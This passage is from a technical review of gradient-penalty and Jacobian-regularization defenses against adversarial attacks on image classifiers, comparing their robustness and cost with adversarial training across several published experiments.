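Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, mainly with FGSM and a one-step targeted version. When perturbations were large, the regularized networks generally resisted FGSM examples made on other networks better than adversarially trained networks did. The regularized networks were more vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients, and those examples fooled all the other networks equally well.

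Masking usually produces the opposite result. In the same experiments, FGSM attacks on distilled MNIST networks left most images unchanged because the networks' gradients had vanished. The regularized networks also gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did, so their small gradients did not come from extreme confidence.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label images that attacks had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, people agreed with the wrong answer for 16.4% of images made against the regularized network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary one. The attack had to change some digits so much that they looked like different digits. The study was small, and the differences between the two networks in how reasonable people found the mistakes fell just short of statistical significance. The claim that the penalty works at least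 as well as adversarial training rests largely on tests with one-step attacks and on a comparison with a network adversarially trained only with FGSM.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalized the logits' Jacobian instead. They justify this with an estimate of the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, which is at least about

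$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

if the logits change linearly. Their main test used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the nearby boundaries as flat and steps to the closest one. DeepFool divides differences between logits by their slopes, so large logits alone cannot stop it. The table shows the average size of the change it needed, as a share of the image's ℓ2 length.

| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: change | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: change |
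|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the change needed to fool the network without reducing clean accuracy. But adversarial training barely helped in this experiment, so it was a much weaker version than training with PGD, and beating it is only weak evidence for the penalty. The other attacks were FGSM and one that changes a few pixels at a time. Against the pixel attack, the loss-gradient penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty on MNIST.

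Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished. On MNIST, this gave slightly better results than using it from the start. BANG, by contrast, worked better when used from the start. Jakubovitz and Giryes listed BANG among earlier defenses but did not compare their method with it.

A Jacobian has one row per class, so computing it exactly for ImageNet takes 1,000 rounds of backpropagation. In 2019, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* replaced these with a single round. The method draws a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of the $K$ logits and computes the gradient of $v\cdot z$. On average,

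$$K\,\|\nabla_x (v\cdot z)\|_2^2=\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

and the random errors largely cancel over a batch. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, and clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. The regularized network withstood random noise, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack better than networks trained with weight decay or Dropout.

### Finlay and Oberman's comparison with adversarial training

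Finlay and Oberman knew that many defenses based on small gradients had turned out to be gradient masking. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary Attack, and LogBarrier, which uses information about the decision boundary. They kept the smallest successful change for each image. PGD found the smallest change for most images, but one of the other three attacks found it for a significant share. The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack.

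| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

At 8/255, the penalty increased accuracy from 1% to 41%, far more than any change of optimizer had achieved. Given the results of the gradient-free attack, gradient masking is unlikely to explain most of this gain, though AutoAttack was not yet available to test it further.

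The paper reports that the penalty trails adversarial training by about five points. That is right for the network trained adversarially at 2/255, which beats the penalty in all three accuracy columns, but the one trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead at the larger budget. The penalty's advantage is that it trains more than twice as fast.

The method scaled to ImageNet, where training took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary network. The results were weaker there. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the method raised the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five answers from 9.8% to 47.2%, but at 8/255 the share was only 4.1%.

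### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results with a vision transformer called Swin-B. They started from a network that others had already trained and continued for 100 epochs with the loss

$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=4/255,$$

apart from a factor that accounts for how they scaled the pixels. The penalty has 1.5 times the relative weight that it has in the first-order formula. They compared it with adversarial training that used three steps of PGD, following the best published recipe for ImageNet at the time.

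| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 seconds |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 seconds |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 seconds |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation. The accuracy gap between the two methods grows with the perturbation budget, but under 100-step PGD it stayed below ten percentage points for budgets up to 32/255.

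Several checks suggest that the robustness is real:

- AutoAttack does not rely only on gradients or on cross-entropy.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08.
- Adversarial examples from the adversarially trained network left 63.6% accuracy, while PGD on the network's own gradients left 54%. The network's own gradients were therefore more useful to the attacker.
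- Accuracy fell smoothly toward zero as the budget grew.

No one has published an attack designed for this network, and AutoAttack can badly overestimate robustness, as it did for the front-end network built by Boytsov and colleagues. But transferred examples succeeded against that network where AutoAttack failed, whereas here they did worse than AutoAttack.

The same method also worked on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. A PreActResNet-18 had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the penalty and 42.1% when trained with three-step adversarial training. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts overestimated both accuracies by about seven points, so it was no less reliable for the penalized network.

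Measurements of curvature help explain why adversarial training still gives better robustness. At the clean images, the gradients of the penalized and adversarially trained ImageNet networks had the same average ℓ2 length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The largest curvature of the loss was about 0.8 in both, compared with roughly a million in the ordinary network. But along the path of an attack, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalized network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalty controls the loss only at the image, whereas adversarial training also controls it at the edge of the perturbation budget.

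One-step adversarial training has the same objective as the gradient penalty to first order, but in this setting it collapsed and the gradient penalty did not. The collapse came after about 43 epochs in a network trained on FGSM examples from random starting points. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under PGD.

### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier work found gradient penalties uncompetitive on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to the activation function. Transformers such as Swin use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. To isolate the activation function's effect, the researchers replaced the ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function, and changed nothing else in the network.

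| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one or two points with adversarial training. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) had already reported that smooth activations improve adversarial training without lowering clean accuracy.

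A single unit shows why the penalty is so sensitive to this choice. Suppose a ReLU unit computes $\max(0,ux+b)$. Its slope with respect to the input is $u$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Changing the bias $b$ slightly almost never changes that slope, so the penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. A larger change in $b$ could switch the unit off and remove the slope, but the zero derivative gives gradient descent no information about this. The slope of a smooth unit changes gradually with $b$, so the penalty's derivative shows which way to move $b$ to reduce the penalty.

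The ReLU network in this experiment did not train properly, reaching only 16.9% clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman had successfully trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Their finite-difference method may have helped, because comparing the loss at two points captures the effect of units that switch on or off between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that even smooth networks failed to train with a non-adaptive optimizer, or with too high a learning rate at the start, when the gradient's size changes drastically. In ordinary training, by contrast, SGD, a non-adaptive optimizer, produced the more robust networks.

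It is still unclear how smooth an activation function should be when training with a gradient penalty. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation's smoothness in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU's is only 0.5, so the best activations were smooth but much closer to ReLU than SiLU is. The experiments used one training run per setting and no gradient penalty.

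### The direction of the gradient

The input gradients of robust networks tend to trace the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern can itself produce robustness. They trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image, without limiting the gradient's size. The network had 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

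An earlier version of the reward ignored the gradient's sign. A ResNet-50 with GELU trained with this version satisfied the objective, since its gradients matched the edges almost perfectly. But their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and accuracy under ten-step PGD was 2.8%.

### Masking pixels instead of penalizing gradients

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the input gradient to decide which pixels to hide during training. It adapts the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics to argue that a network cannot both separate classes very sharply and be insensitive everywhere to small changes. The paper's inequality holds for both robust and fragile networks, so it doesn't show how much robustness is possible.

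Their method, ConjMask, fine-tunes a normally trained network. It selects images that the network misclassifies or classifies with less than 20% confidence. In each image, it finds the pixels with the largest product of pixel value and gradient, and blends them with random noise. The network then trains on the altered images. In a second experiment, they added a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that compares the network's output with its output on a plain gray image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

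| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.3% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, with logit penalty | 87.6% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, with logit penalty | 81.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 28.4% |
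| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.9% | 30.7% | 30.5% | 28.1% |

ConjMask alone looks far better than adversarial training against cross-entropy attacks, but it has almost no robustness against an attack on the difference of logits ratio, which ignores the scale of the logits. Zhang and colleagues say that the method works on only one "channel" and point out that it leaves no masking step in the finished network. But a network without such a step can still have masked gradients, and these results look like saturation.

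The results with the logit penalty support that reading. The penalty made the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD much more effective, as one would expect if smaller logits had restored the gradients. Accuracy under this attack fell from 77.0% to 36.9% on ResNet-18 and from 29.5% to 14.6% on a small vision transformer.

Accuracy under the logit-based attack rose to 43.3%, but this may not be real robustness either. The ResNet-18's accuracy differs by 26 points between the two cross-entropy attacks, while for TRADES the two results are almost the same. The gap suggests that plain PGD gets stuck on an uneven loss surface. Nearly all the apparent robustness of logit squeezing, a similar penalty, came from the same problem. The ResNet-18's true robust accuracy is at most 36.9%, and could be much lower if the two versions of Auto-PGD succeed on different images.

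Another method from 2026 reduces the network's sensitivity without computing input gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* penalizes sensitivity along a small set of directions that training recomputes at every step. On images with 784 pixels, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations, while seven random ones accounted for almost none. Adversarial examples transferred from two other networks were considerably less effective than direct attacks, which is evidence against gradient masking. At large perturbation budgets, multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better.

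### Why gradient penalties have held up, and what they cost

Unlike BANG, private training or sharpness-aware minimization, the gradient penalty directly penalizes the effect of pixel changes. To first order, it has the same objective as adversarial training.

The penalty is also harder to satisfy through saturation than the one-pixel example suggests, because larger logits increase it on every misclassified image. For example, if a misclassified image has a margin of −1 and the margin has a slope of 20, the slope of the loss is 14.6. Multiplying the logits by five raises that slope to 99. ImageNet networks make many mistakes, which should discourage saturation. Mistakes are rare on an easy dataset such as MNIST, so this effect is weaker there.

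The ImageNet training recipe probably helped as well. It included label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true class to about 90%. With 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the true class's logit leads the others by about 9, and a larger lead increases the loss. Nobody has tested how much robustness the penalty would provide without label smoothing.

The penalty also has a similar price to adversarial training. The table compares clean accuracy in the three main experiments.

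| Experiment | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 77.7% | 69.8% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points, and it falls further with a stronger penalty. On ImageNet, raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy from 51.6% to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

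The penalized networks have higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ones in all three rows, but the comparison on CIFAR-10 is biased in their favor. In the first row, adversarial training at 2/255 would have kept 93.8% clean accuracy and still been more robust than the penalty at both budgets tested. In the second row, the adversarially trained network was weak by current standards, well below the average of the CIFAR-10 networks Bunzel collected. Many of those networks are larger or trained on extra data, and no one has yet trained a comparable network with a gradient penalty alone.
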